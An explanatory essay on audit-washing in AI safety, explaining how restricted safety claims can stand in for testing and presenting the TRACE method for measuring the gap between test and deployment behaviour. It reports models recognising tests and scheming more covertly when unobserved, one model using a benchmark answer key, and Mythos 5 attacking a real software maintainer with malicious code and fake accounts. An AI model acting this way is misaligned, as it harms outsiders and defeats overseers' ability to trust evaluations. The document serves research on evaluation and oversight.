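# Audit-washing in AI safety: how cautious claims can stand in for testing

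## What audit-washing is and how cautious wording can produce it

Audit-washing means getting credit for an audit that was inadequate or never done. The term is modeled on greenwashing, and researchers adopted it in the early 2020s while studying software that screens job applicants or ranks social media posts. In AI safety, the problem concerns companies' reports on how dangerous their models are. A company can mislead readers by claiming too much, or by claiming very little in such careful wording that readers assume someone ran tests to find out where the limits lay.

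Suppose two developers, A and B, each publish this sentence about a model they are about to release: "We found no evidence that the model hides its actions from users under the conditions we assessed, and we do not extend this conclusion to ordinary use." Developer A wrote it after weeks of testing. Its staff gave the model several hundred tasks in which hiding a mistake would have helped it, and scored what it did. They then repeated the tasks, presented as a customer's everyday work. The second set of scores varied too much to support a conclusion, so A limited its claim to the test conditions. Developer B ran no tests. Two employees read the training records, the company's safety policy and some results for an earlier model, saw no mention of hidden actions, and wrote the sentence the same afternoon.

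The sentence is true in both cases, because B did assess something under some conditions and found no evidence. A reader who has only the text cannot tell which developer ran its model.

Outsiders seldom learn much more from a company's other publications. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on the leading AI companies, observes that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists typical claims alongside the material that companies usually leave out. One example is "External red team found no CBRN uplift above threshold". (A red team attacks a system to expose its faults, and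 CBRN uplift is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.) According to the paper, companies almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold when they make claims of this type.

### Claims, tests and audits

A safety claim is a published statement that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. Vishwarupe and Flechais's group counts a score on a general-knowledge benchmark as a safety claim only when it is used to argue that a model is fit for release or that its safeguards suffice. Safety claims often appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

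Behavioural testing means running the model and scoring what it does. Developer A did this and Developer B did not. Reviewing documents about a model is the right method for some questions, such as who may approve a release or who can copy the model, but it cannot show how the model behaves.

An audit is an assessment of a system or organisation against stated expectations, made to hold someone to account. This definition follows Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, who also require the assessment to be independent, though the auditors may work for the company that made the system if they are separate from the team that built it. The definition does not require auditors to run any tests. An audit of a company's security practices might consist wholly of interviews and records, so readers cannot infer from the word "audited" that anyone tested a system's behaviour. Partly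 for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to carry an assurance level, which states how much confidence its conclusions deserve given how much the auditor checked. They propose four levels and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest.

It also matters who does the audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in the field, sorts AI audits by the auditor's relation to the company. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contractual tie to the company carry out third-party audits. Birhane and colleagues instead count any auditor with a contract as internal, while Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for outside auditors who may well work under an agreement with the company they examine.

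Critics think companies have exploited this looseness. Two makers of hiring software, pymetrics and HireVue, commissioned outside audits. The contractors for pymetrics examined its code, tested the system on deliberately biased data, and published their method and results. When pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", researchers objected in an open letter because the company had paid for it and its employees had helped write it up. HireVue's auditor relied on documents and interviews. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings, and readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. The pymetrics dispute was about independence, and outsiders could inspect the tests. HireVue's case is closer to the problem with Developer B, because outsiders could not easily find out what the auditor had examined.

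### Goodman and Trehu's four questions

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, gave audit-washing an early and full treatment in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022). Lawmakers in Europe and North America were starting to require audits of algorithms, but Goodman and Trehu pointed out that nobody had settled what such an audit was. They called it "fanciful" to expect one to work like an established financial audit. The sociologist Mona Sloane had already raised the danger of audit-washing in a 2021 essay, which they cite. Goodman and Trehu then spelled out what an audit must specify before anyone should give it credit.

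The think tank's edition, the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, arranges this as four questions:

- Who conducts the audit, with what qualifications, independence and access to data?
- What does the audit cover: the code, the model's outputs, the people who act on them, and at which stage of the system's life?
- Why is the audit taking place: to check compliance with a law, to confirm that a product works as its maker says, or to serve some wider ethical aim?
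- How does the auditor proceed, both in the sense of "by what means" and in the sense of "by what standards"?

If the answers are vague, the company "can claim credit without doing the work". Goodman and Trehu think such an audit is at best meaningless and at worst an excuse for the harm it was supposed to prevent.

Developers A and B could give identical answers to the first three questions. Each checked its own model, for concealment, before release, to reassure the public. They differ only in how they checked. Goodman and Trehu use British regulators' division of audits into three kinds. A technical audit looks at data and code, an empirical audit measures a system's effects through its inputs and outputs, and a governance audit reviews procedures. Developer A carried out a small empirical audit, while Developer B carried out something like a governance audit and reported it in words that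 suit an empirical one.

Some of the paper's examples involve a different failing. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and in July 2020 the auditors delivered an 89-page report that harshly criticised the company's decisions. Goodman and Trehu accept that these auditors were independent, but object that the audit followed no set standard and that nothing obliged the company to act on it. Google's case is closer to the subject here. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Google submitted an outside assessment of its privacy programme that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the same period. Such an assessment measures a firm against its own goals, which makes a clean result easier to get.

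Greenwashing, an older term, means misleading customers about how environmentally friendly a product or company is. In the 1960s, for example, hotels put up notices asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, and saved money on laundry. *Beware safety-washing*, an essay from an online forum on AI risk, defines safetywashing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that a company gives safety a high priority, when this is not so. The harms it lists include a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to spend money on safety, since a company can get credit for safety from a label. *Safety Washing*, a later paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the term more broadly to the systematic overestimation of model safety by current evaluation methods, which can happen without any company intending to mislead.

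Audit-washing is narrower than any of these. It concerns the check on a product, so a company can be guilty of it even if the product turns out to be harmless. Even if Developer B's model never hides anything, B has no grounds for the confidence that readers will place in its sentence. Audit-washing and safety-washing do overlap in practice. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) warn in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing".

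### Why careful claims have become necessary

Developers have good reason to write cautiously, because some models can tell when they are being tested, and a model that behaves differently under test gives results that may not carry over to ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was working on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic researchers also looked for internal signs that a model took its situation for a test, and found them in about 26% of the problems in one programming benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, against under 1% of real conversations. Such signs do not prove that the model acted differently. Work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research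 comes closer to proof: a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fell when they introduced such reasoning. A low rate of bad behaviour in a test is therefore weak support for a claim about deployment, unless someone has also examined the model in conditions that resemble deployment.

Vishwarupe and Shadbolt's group respond by proposing the restricted claim, a safety claim explicitly narrowed to what the evidence supports. They apply this to the OpenAI and Apollo research, which included training meant to reduce covert behaviour. The broad claim would be that the training made such behaviour acceptably rare in deployment. The restricted claim is that it reduced covert actions under the reported evaluation conditions, and that this result cannot by itself establish a lasting reduction in ordinary use. To determine how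 much to narrow a claim, an auditor compares the model's scores in two contexts. A test-like context has the features of an evaluation, which a model may recognise, while a deployment-like context is built to resemble ordinary use. Running the same task on the same model version in the deployment-like context is called replay, and the difference between the two scores is the Evaluation Differential of the paper's title.

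The paper's closing ethics statement lists ways others might abuse its method. One is that the vocabulary of restricted claims could be used to "manufacture an appearance of audit ...". The paper's reporting requirements are intended to make this detectable, but it concedes that none of its protections is complete.

### How this differs from exaggeration

An exaggerated claim goes beyond its evidence, and further testing can expose it. If a company announces that its model never hides its actions, a single example of the model hiding one refutes the claim. Developer B's sentence can't be refuted this way. If a researcher later catches B's model concealing an error from a paying customer, B can correctly reply that it expressly declined to extend its conclusion to ordinary use. But readers of the sentence will wrongly infer that someone tested how far the conclusion holds and limited the claim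 to what the evidence supported.

Toning down B's sentence would not fix it the way it usually fixes an exaggeration, because a milder version would only look more scrupulous. A reader who wants to catch B has to ask for the record of the runs rather than examine the wording.

B can benefit from its sentence even though, read literally, it gives no information about ordinary use and nothing to rely on. A system card accompanies a model that the company is offering to customers, and people read it to decide whether the company has tested the model carefully. Many will take a precise limit as a sign that it has. Financial auditing has a related problem called the expectations gap, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the distance between what the public believes audits guarantee and auditors' narrower mandate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also connects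 audit-washing with a "superficial sense of rigor" that can distract people from harms or even excuse them.

Audit-washing doesn't require an intent to deceive. B's two employees may sincerely believe that reading the files was an assessment. They could have avoided the problem by adding that they reviewed documents and did not run the model. A developer that ran the original test, skipped the replay and says so is not audit-washing either, because readers can tell how weak its claim is.

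*The Evaluation Differential* warns of a foreseeable misuse. It names no company that has used the language of restricted claims to make an untested model look better, and there had been little opportunity to do so when it was written in May 2026. The paper applies its method only to public accounts of earlier evaluations, and it lists a first audit with a frontier lab as the most urgent remaining work.

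The nearest documented case comes from forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five laboratories' public audit reports against a US standard for checking software that analyses DNA samples in criminal cases, and concludes that all five could pass as compliant. The standard's drafters had wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software based on the failures they observed, but none of the audits set such a restriction, and the reports omitted details that an outsider would need to verify them. The paper attributes this partly to the standard's wording, since laboratories could satisfy a requirement to "address" or "consider" a matter with little or no testing. The laboratories still did more than Developer B, because they measured the software's performance, though narrowly. In the federal case *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted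 compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results as evidence.

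## How a restricted safety claim is derived from tests

Developer A narrowed its claim after it disguised its tasks as everyday work, reran them, and got scores that varied too much to support a broader claim. *The Evaluation Differential*, by Vishwarupe and colleagues, turns this kind of repeat test into a procedure called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). An auditor states the claim in measurable terms, builds test-like and deployment-like versions of the task, collects signs that the model responds to the difference, reruns the task in the deployment-like version, and narrows the claim to fit the result. TRACE starts from an existing evaluation instead of adding a benchmark, and ends with a report that sets the original claim beside the restricted one and gives the reason for the change.

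### Scoping the claim

The claim "our model rarely schemes" (covertly pursues aims that its developers and users did not give it) is too vague to check. To make it checkable, the auditor records the developer's exact words, then specifies which behaviour they refer to, how to score it, whether a high score is good or bad, which version of the model produced the evidence, and what kind of use the claim covers.

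The auditor also notes the claim's logical form, because a test result can support some forms and not others. An existence claim states that the model can do something. A bound states that a behaviour is no more frequent in use than in the test, or no less frequent if the behaviour is desirable. A prevalence claim gives a figure for how often the behaviour occurs in use, and a threshold claim compares that rate with a limit, as in "the model schemes in at most 10% of its work".

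### The Evaluation Differential

Write T for the average score in test-like contexts and D for the average score in deployment-like ones. The Evaluation Differential is then

ED = T − D

The score can simply be 1 when the model schemes and 0 when it does not, so that T and D are rates of scheming. To find ED for one task, the auditor averages the scores of many responses in test-like contexts and many in deployment-like contexts, then takes the difference between the two averages. ED for the whole evaluation is the average of these differences over all the tasks. "Context" means everything surrounding the task, including the model's standing instructions, its tools, and any phrasing or formatting typical of evaluators. The task, the model version and the scoring rule must stay the same across contexts. If an AI judge scores realistic transcripts more harshly than artificial ones, ED will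 partly reflect that difference in scoring.

Each behaviour has its own ED, and the meaning of the sign depends on the behaviour. If a model schemes less often in tests than in use, ED is negative and the test makes the model look safer than it is. For capabilities, a positive ED means the test makes the model look more capable than it is in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect a positive ED on the BrowseComp questions where Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the answer key, because a customer's research question has no answer key.

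To compare behaviours scored on different scales, an auditor can use the normalised form:

nED = ED / (s + ε)

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, the square root of the average of the two sets' variances. The small constant ε, between 0.001 and 0.01, prevents division by a number near zero when the scores hardly vary. A behaviour that appears in 5% of test runs and 25% of deployment-like runs has an ED of −0.20 and an nED of about −0.6, a medium-sized effect by the usual statistical convention. The paper recommends reporting both figures but treats the raw ED as the main one for policy because it is easier to read.

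A single average score cannot reveal ED, however many runs go into it. The paper proves this with two hypothetical models and an evaluation that draws half its contexts from the test-like set and half from the deployment-like set. The first model shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in deployment-like ones, so its average is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and its ED is 1 − 0 = 1. The second model shows the behaviour half the time in both sets, so its average is also ½, but its ED is ½ − ½ = 0.

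If the first model instead never showed the behaviour in tests and always showed it in use, the average would still be ½, but ED would be −1. More runs would only estimate the ½ more precisely. A benchmark with only test-like contexts is worse still, because it estimates T but gives no information about D.

### Building the two sets of contexts

The claim now depends on whether the two sets of contexts differ in the right way. TRACE checks this with a "cue naturalness audit". The auditor records how each set came about, then asks people to sort samples from both sets without telling them which set each sample came from. If the raters sort them well, the sets differ in ways that people can see, and the auditor lists the features that revealed the difference. If the raters do no better than chance, the case for a real difference is weaker, though the model may pick up on features that people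 miss. An AI judge can repeat the sorting as a further check, but its answers do not show what the audited model detects.

The sorting shows only that the sets differ. A deployment-like set could pass and still be a poor copy of real use, or just another style of test. TRACE partly addresses this by building several deployment-like sets from different plausible uses and checking that ED does not depend on any one of them.

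The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built one such setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. The setting makes this result more relevant to AI labs than an abstract quiz about sabotage would be, but it covers only one kind of workplace.

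### Evidence that models recognise tests

Before running a full replay, the auditor collects existing evidence that the model treats the two sets differently. TRACE puts differences in scored behaviour first, because an outsider can measure them with only a customer's access. The auditor also looks for statements by the model that it is being tested, internal signs that it recognises a test, and cues that seem to change its behaviour. Reading internal signs usually requires the developer's help, and Vishwarupe and colleagues did not want outside audits to depend on that.

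Models' written remarks about being tested are easy to collect, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts contained remarks about being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a way to look for unstated recognition by translating a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Researchers can then count how often the descriptions refer to a test.

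Anthropic's rates from this count were 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% in the destructive-coding test, and under 1% in real conversations. The model itself never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts.

These percentages depend on the translation being right, and it sometimes isn't. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text, and that mistakes about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticizes the method but accepts that this particular measure tracks something real. It notes that the measure moved in the expected direction when researchers made prompts more realistic, and also when they steered the model towards or away from awareness of a test by adjusting its activations directly.

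Even a perfect measurement of recognition would not be an ED. Anthropic's figures do not include matching scores for behaviour in deployment-like contexts, so they are a reason to run a replay but cannot be used to predict its result.

In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training a model against scheming made covert actions rarer in tests, but it also made the model more aware of its situation. The improvement might therefore reflect better conduct or a better ability to recognise tests. When the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about tests, it took covert actions substantially more often than in the standard evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that awareness of the test accounted for at least part of the measured improvement.

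D is still unknown. If ordinary use gives the model little reason to suspect a test, D should be closer to the rate with awareness suppressed than to the rate in the standard test. But ordinary use differs from those experiments in many other ways, and the researchers did not run the model in a deployment-like context. Their public report also sets no scheming limit that an auditor could compare with D.

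Other models may react differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem, who steered models' awareness of tests and found that the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction. It also describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. Steering this model towards deployment made it add fewer type hints. Because the researchers had created the difference, they could check whether a method for finding such differences worked.

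ED can occur even when a model does not recognize that it is being tested. In work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, AISI found a 24-point gap on its grading scale between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. A test that used only questions would therefore give a misleading measure of sycophancy in a model whose users mostly make statements.

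### Replay and cue ablation

Once both sets of contexts are built, the auditor can run the replay and compute ED. Few auditors have the resources to rerun a whole evaluation, so most will replay a sample and report the replay coverage, the share of the original evaluation they reran. The result applies only to the version tested, so a developer that updates its model needs a new replay.

The auditor uses cue ablation to look for the cause of any gap. They remove the suspicious features listed in the sorting exercise one at a time, perhaps first the benchmark-style formatting and then the evaluator's phrasing. A cue counts only if removing it changes ED enough to affect the claim. This method can miss cues that work together. If either the formatting or the phrasing is enough to reveal the test, removing just one will change nothing, and the auditor may wrongly dismiss both.

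The OpenAI and Apollo experiments come close to ablating a single cue, the model's own reasoning about tests. They show that ablation cannot replace replay, because a test with one cue removed may still look nothing like a customer's work.

### The four labels

The auditor then compares ED with the claim's logical form and assigns one of four labels. The wording in the last column applies these labels to a model that schemed in 5% of its test runs.

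| Label | When it applies | What the developer can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | An existence claim, or a bound that the measured direction of ED supports | The original claim, with its conditions stated: "The model can scheme, and did so in 5% of test runs." |
| ED-degraded | A claim about the rate in use, where ED is clearly not zero | A weaker claim: "It schemed in 5% of test runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably higher." |
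| ED-inverted | A claim that the rate in use stays within a limit, where ED implies a breach | The test result only: "It schemed in 5% of test runs. We withdraw our claim about ordinary use." |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which the auditor cannot estimate ED, or can estimate it only very roughly | A provisional claim: "It schemed in 5% of test runs. We could not estimate the rate in ordinary use, and this is the evidence that would settle it." |

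Some tests deliberately make bad behaviour more likely, so their results can still support an upper bound on how often it happens in use. The bound holds if evaluators push a model towards bad behaviour harder than any customer would, and a replay confirms that the model behaves better in ordinary use. The auditor has to check that the rate is higher in the test than in use, and can't assume so because the evaluators intended it.

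The same evaluation can get different labels depending on the claim it is used to support. BrowseComp results are ED-stable as evidence that the model can do web research under benchmark conditions, but ED-degraded as an estimate of how well it does customers' research. For Anthropic's figures on test recognition, Vishwarupe and colleagues label the claim about programming ability on SWE-bench undetermined. They call the destructive-coding result a candidate for inversion because a model might suppress this harmful behaviour when it recognises a test. Only a replay could confirm that the result is inverted.

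Developers have begun to publish restricted claims like this. OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publication. It says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The clarification could hold whether the ED is large, small or zero. TRACE adds a label and, where possible, an estimate to show how far behaviour in use might differ from behaviour in the test.

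### A worked example of inversion

Suppose a developer claims that its model schemes in at most 10% of ordinary use, on the strength of a test in which it schemed 5% of the time. Further evidence puts ED at −0.20. Since ED = T − D, the rate in deployment is

D = T − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

The model would scheme in 25% of ordinary use, two and a half times the limit, although it passed the test comfortably. A claim that D stays at or below a limit L fails when ED is less than T − L. Here T − L is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and ED is −0.20, so the claim fails. It is ED-inverted, and the developer must withdraw it for deployment. For a desirable behaviour that has to stay above a limit, such as refusing dangerous requests, the claim fails when ED is greater than T − L.

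The example takes −0.20 as given, but an auditor has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. Suppose the auditor runs the model 200 times in each kind of context and sees scheming in 10 test-like runs and 50 deployment-like ones. If the runs are independent, the standard error of ED is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.034

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about −0.20 ± 0.07, or −0.27 to −0.13. The whole interval is below −0.05, so the breach is established.

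With 20 runs per context, the auditor might see scheming in one test-like run and five deployment-like ones. These rates are the same as before, but the interval widens to −0.20 ± 0.21, which runs from −0.41 to just above zero. The data are therefore compatible with both a severe breach and no difference. The right label is ED-undetermined, and the developer must not treat the failure to establish a breach as evidence that its model is within the limit.

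The deployment-like runs alone lead to the same verdicts. Fifty cases of scheming in 200 runs put D between about 19% and 31%, above the 10% limit, while five in 20 put it between about 6% and 44%, a range that includes the limit. An auditor who has completed a replay can therefore compare D with the limit directly and use ED to show how misleading the original test was. Rates near the limit require far more runs. If the model schemed in 12% of deployment-like runs, the auditor would need about 1,000 of them before the whole interval was above 10%.

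If the 200 runs consist of 20 tasks run ten times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing when a task is repeated, the auditor learns little more than from 20 runs, and the interval should again be close to ± 0.21. TRACE therefore calls for bootstrap intervals. The auditor repeatedly draws a random selection of the tasks and contexts, recomputes ED each time, and reports how widely the results vary. If an AI judge did the scoring, the auditor also needs to estimate the judge's errors separately.

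### AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 incident

After *The Evaluation Differential* appeared, AISI carried out a replay study, though it did not use TRACE. The study followed an incident in AISI's tests of how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) said when introducing its follow-up study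 in October that no real-world harm had resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. If that belief drove the attack, evidence against it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by returning the model to the moment before it submitted the code. On long tasks a model works from a summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

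After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. This resembles cue ablation in reverse, because the researchers added signs that the situation was real instead of removing signs that it was a test. The result suggests that the model's stated belief in a simulation did little to cause the attack. It also supports scoring behaviour, as TRACE does, over relying on a model's own account, because an auditor who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have been reassured.

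The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

Anthropic's later models did better, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognition of the test. In TRACE's terms, Opus 5.5 has a T of zero and an unknown ED, so a claim that it will not attack outsiders in ordinary use is ED-undetermined. GPT-5.5's zero is doubtful because its stated reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well attack where the obstacles were smaller.

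A model that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual, which makes ED for bad behaviour negative, but one that believes its surroundings are fake may behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which makes ED positive. In 89% of runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers therefore treat its 32% result with caution, and they left the model out of the incident replay.

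None of these figures is an ED. Subtracting the incident's 21% (nine of 43 runs) from the 60% in simulation would not give one, because the tasks differed and so did the conduct being counted. AISI could not responsibly have rerun the attack on the live internet to get a proper comparison, and in general nobody should test behaviour that harms outsiders in the most realistic context.

### Who decides what ordinary use looks like

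Whether a claim passes can depend on which deployment-like contexts the tester chooses. Under the same 10% limit, a developer might replay its test as short, routine requests, find scheming in 7% of runs, and pass the claim. An outside auditor might replay that test as long, unsupervised projects, find scheming in 25% of runs, and fail the claim, even though both computed ED correctly.

Developers have a good case for choosing which contexts to test, because they hold the records of what customers do. Anthropic could compare its tests with real conversations, whereas AISI had to construct an imitation. But a developer that chooses alone can pick the contexts in which its model does best, much as Google's privacy assessment measured the company against its own goals. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the central governance question for their method, and warn of "compliance theatre" in which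 an audit only confirms what the developer was already prepared to approve. They want developers to disclose their replay coverage, outsiders to be able to contest the choice of contexts, and independent auditors or institutions that use the models to take part in making it. They do not say whose choice should prevail when the parties disagree.

The follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident is a partial precedent for sharing the work. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, a larger group saw redacted versions, and the two organisations published separate analyses. AISI also arranged to give the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for its own review. Similarly, a developer could supply records of real use, and an outsider could select the contexts from them. If they still disagree about what counts as ordinary use, they can publish an ED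 for each version, which at least shows readers how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

Sometimes no version is defensible. The auditor must then stop, label the claim ED-undetermined, and state which of two obstacles was responsible. The first is a lack of access, money or tools, which more resources would fix. The second is that the task exists only as a test, like a competition problem or a scenario invented by a red team, so it has no everyday version for the auditor to find, even with more funding.

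Cybersecurity exercises fall between the two. Real exercises often contain simulated parts, so a model that thinks it is in a simulation may be right, and it is hard to know what a realistic replay should look like. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned one while it was attacking a real person, and some models have made similar remarks in ordinary deployment.

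## How the same wording can be produced without the tests

Developer B wrote its sentence in one afternoon from a few documents. With a little more effort, it could make the sentence look official by attaching one of TRACE's labels, following a loosely worded standard, or hiring a certifier to approve its management. None of these steps would require B to run the several hundred tasks that Developer A ran. Developers that do test their models can also get an undeserved clean result by carefully choosing what to test and what to compare it with.

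### Labels that need no replay

B can call any claim ED-undetermined, because the label applies whenever an auditor cannot estimate ED, and estimating ED requires running tests. B can also claim that its model can do something under test conditions. One observed instance is enough to make that claim ED-stable, so B could cite a run from someone else's benchmark and skip the replay.

An auditor who tried to estimate ED and failed can describe the deployment-like contexts they built and rejected, or the runs whose results varied too much. B can say only that it lacked the time or money. TRACE also requires a statement of what evidence would settle the question, but B could write that with little effort. Replay coverage is better evidence of testing, because in B's report it would be zero or missing.

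Vishwarupe and colleagues applied TRACE to three published incidents by assigning labels from documents, without running a model. They labeled the BrowseComp result ED-degraded when developers use it to estimate how well Claude Opus 4.6 does web research for customers. They define this label as applying to claims about a rate that have a "non-trivial measured ED". Nobody had measured ED here, and they acknowledge that it is unknown for the whole benchmark without a replay. Their definitions therefore point to ED-undetermined, the label they gave the SWE-bench Verified result, which lacks the same measurement.

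One reason to treat the two results differently is that the sign of ED is predictable for the BrowseComp questions where the model used the answer key, while for SWE-bench Verified there are only internal indications that the model recognised a test. But the sign of ED on some questions is not enough to work out its size across the benchmark. Suppose a model found the key to 10 questions out of 1,000 and would otherwise have got all ten wrong. The shortcut would have raised its score by one percentage point, and calling the score "degraded" would make it sound much less reliable than it was.

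The paper also uses a label outside its four, describing OpenAI and Apollo's result as a "structural ED-inversion risk" because the public report set no limit that the model could have breached. This is a reasonable description of the evidence, but a developer could abuse the same freedom by inventing a gentler label for a claim it ought to withdraw.

Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that their examples rely on public reports and "demonstrate the framework's structure" without reproducing any measurements. They add that companies choose strategically what to disclose, so the examples carry whatever bias those choices introduced. This is a fair defence of illustrations in a paper that introduces a method, but a developer could copy the format for its own model and leave out the explanation. The paper's summary table has a column for the label but none for ED, so a report that copied it would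 give each label without an estimate, interval or number of runs.

### Choosing the claim and the comparison

A developer whose claim fails can change the claim, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "restricted-claim shopping". The model in the worked example schemed in 5% of test runs and 25% of ordinary use, against a limit of 10%. If the developer raises the limit to 30%, the claim passes. If the developer drops the rate and says that the model "can complete coding projects without scheming", the claim is true even though the model schemes in a quarter of them.

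TRACE makes this harder by requiring the auditor to set the limit in advance and print the original claim beside the restricted one. Readers still have to notice that the second is weaker. A developer can also avoid the comparison by choosing the weak wording before the audit begins, because that wording then counts as the original and the two columns match. An outsider would have to look for the stronger wording elsewhere, perhaps in the company's safety policy or the system card for its previous model.

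A developer can also submit only the convenient claims for audit. If a system card makes twenty claims and the developer submits the three most likely to pass, the audit can be rigorous and its report accurate while readers wrongly assume that the other seventeen were checked too. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a public registry that would give every claim in a system card its own identifier and audit status, so that unaudited claims would show up as gaps. But the registry would list only claims that developers had chosen to publish, so a developer that suspected a problem could avoid a gap by making no claim about it.

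Developers can also exploit their control over what counts as ordinary use. The crude way is to build deployment-like contexts that barely differ from the test, so that the model behaves the same in both, ED comes out near zero, and the claim looks stable. TRACE's blind sorting exercise should expose this, because the raters would struggle to tell the two sets apart. It would not expose a developer that trained its model on the contexts used in the replay, so that the model behaved well only there. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some of the deployment-like sets hidden from the developer. They accept that ordinary use is too varied for this to close the gap, and that someone would still have to monitor the model after release.

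### A forensic standard that permits minimal testing

Whether following a published standard guards against such choices depends on what the standard requires. ASB 018, the American forensic standard that Jin and colleagues studied, dates from 2020. It covers software that calculates a likelihood ratio, a number comparing how well DNA evidence fits two explanations, such as that a suspect did or did not contribute to a sample. Before using the software in casework, a laboratory must carry out an "internal validation", which is supposed to establish the kinds of sample on which the software is reliable. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated.

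Jin and colleagues wrote down the least that could satisfy each sentence of the standard that says what a validation "shall" do. They took "sufficient studies", for example, to require only that the laboratory had tested at least two samples that captured some source of variability. They then read five reports, totaling over 280 pages, on STRmix, a leading program of this kind. New York City's medical examiner's office had produced two of the reports, and three other laboratories had produced one each. All five met the standard on this permissive reading.

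An accreditor might read ASB 018 more strictly. Only the Maryland State Police report claims to comply with the standard, and three of the others predate it. The study therefore shows how little the standard can require, but does not show that it made anyone's testing worse.

The standard says that validations shall "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision, wording that a laboratory can claim to satisfy without measuring all four. Precision here is how much the likelihood ratio varies when the software analyses the same input repeatedly. New York's later validation measured it using eight samples with DNA from two to five people, while Maryland used a single sample with DNA from four. The Palm Beach sheriff's laboratory did not measure the precision of the version it was validating. It suggested that an earlier validation of an older version, together with its other experiments,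 was enough. Developer B similarly relied on results for an earlier model.

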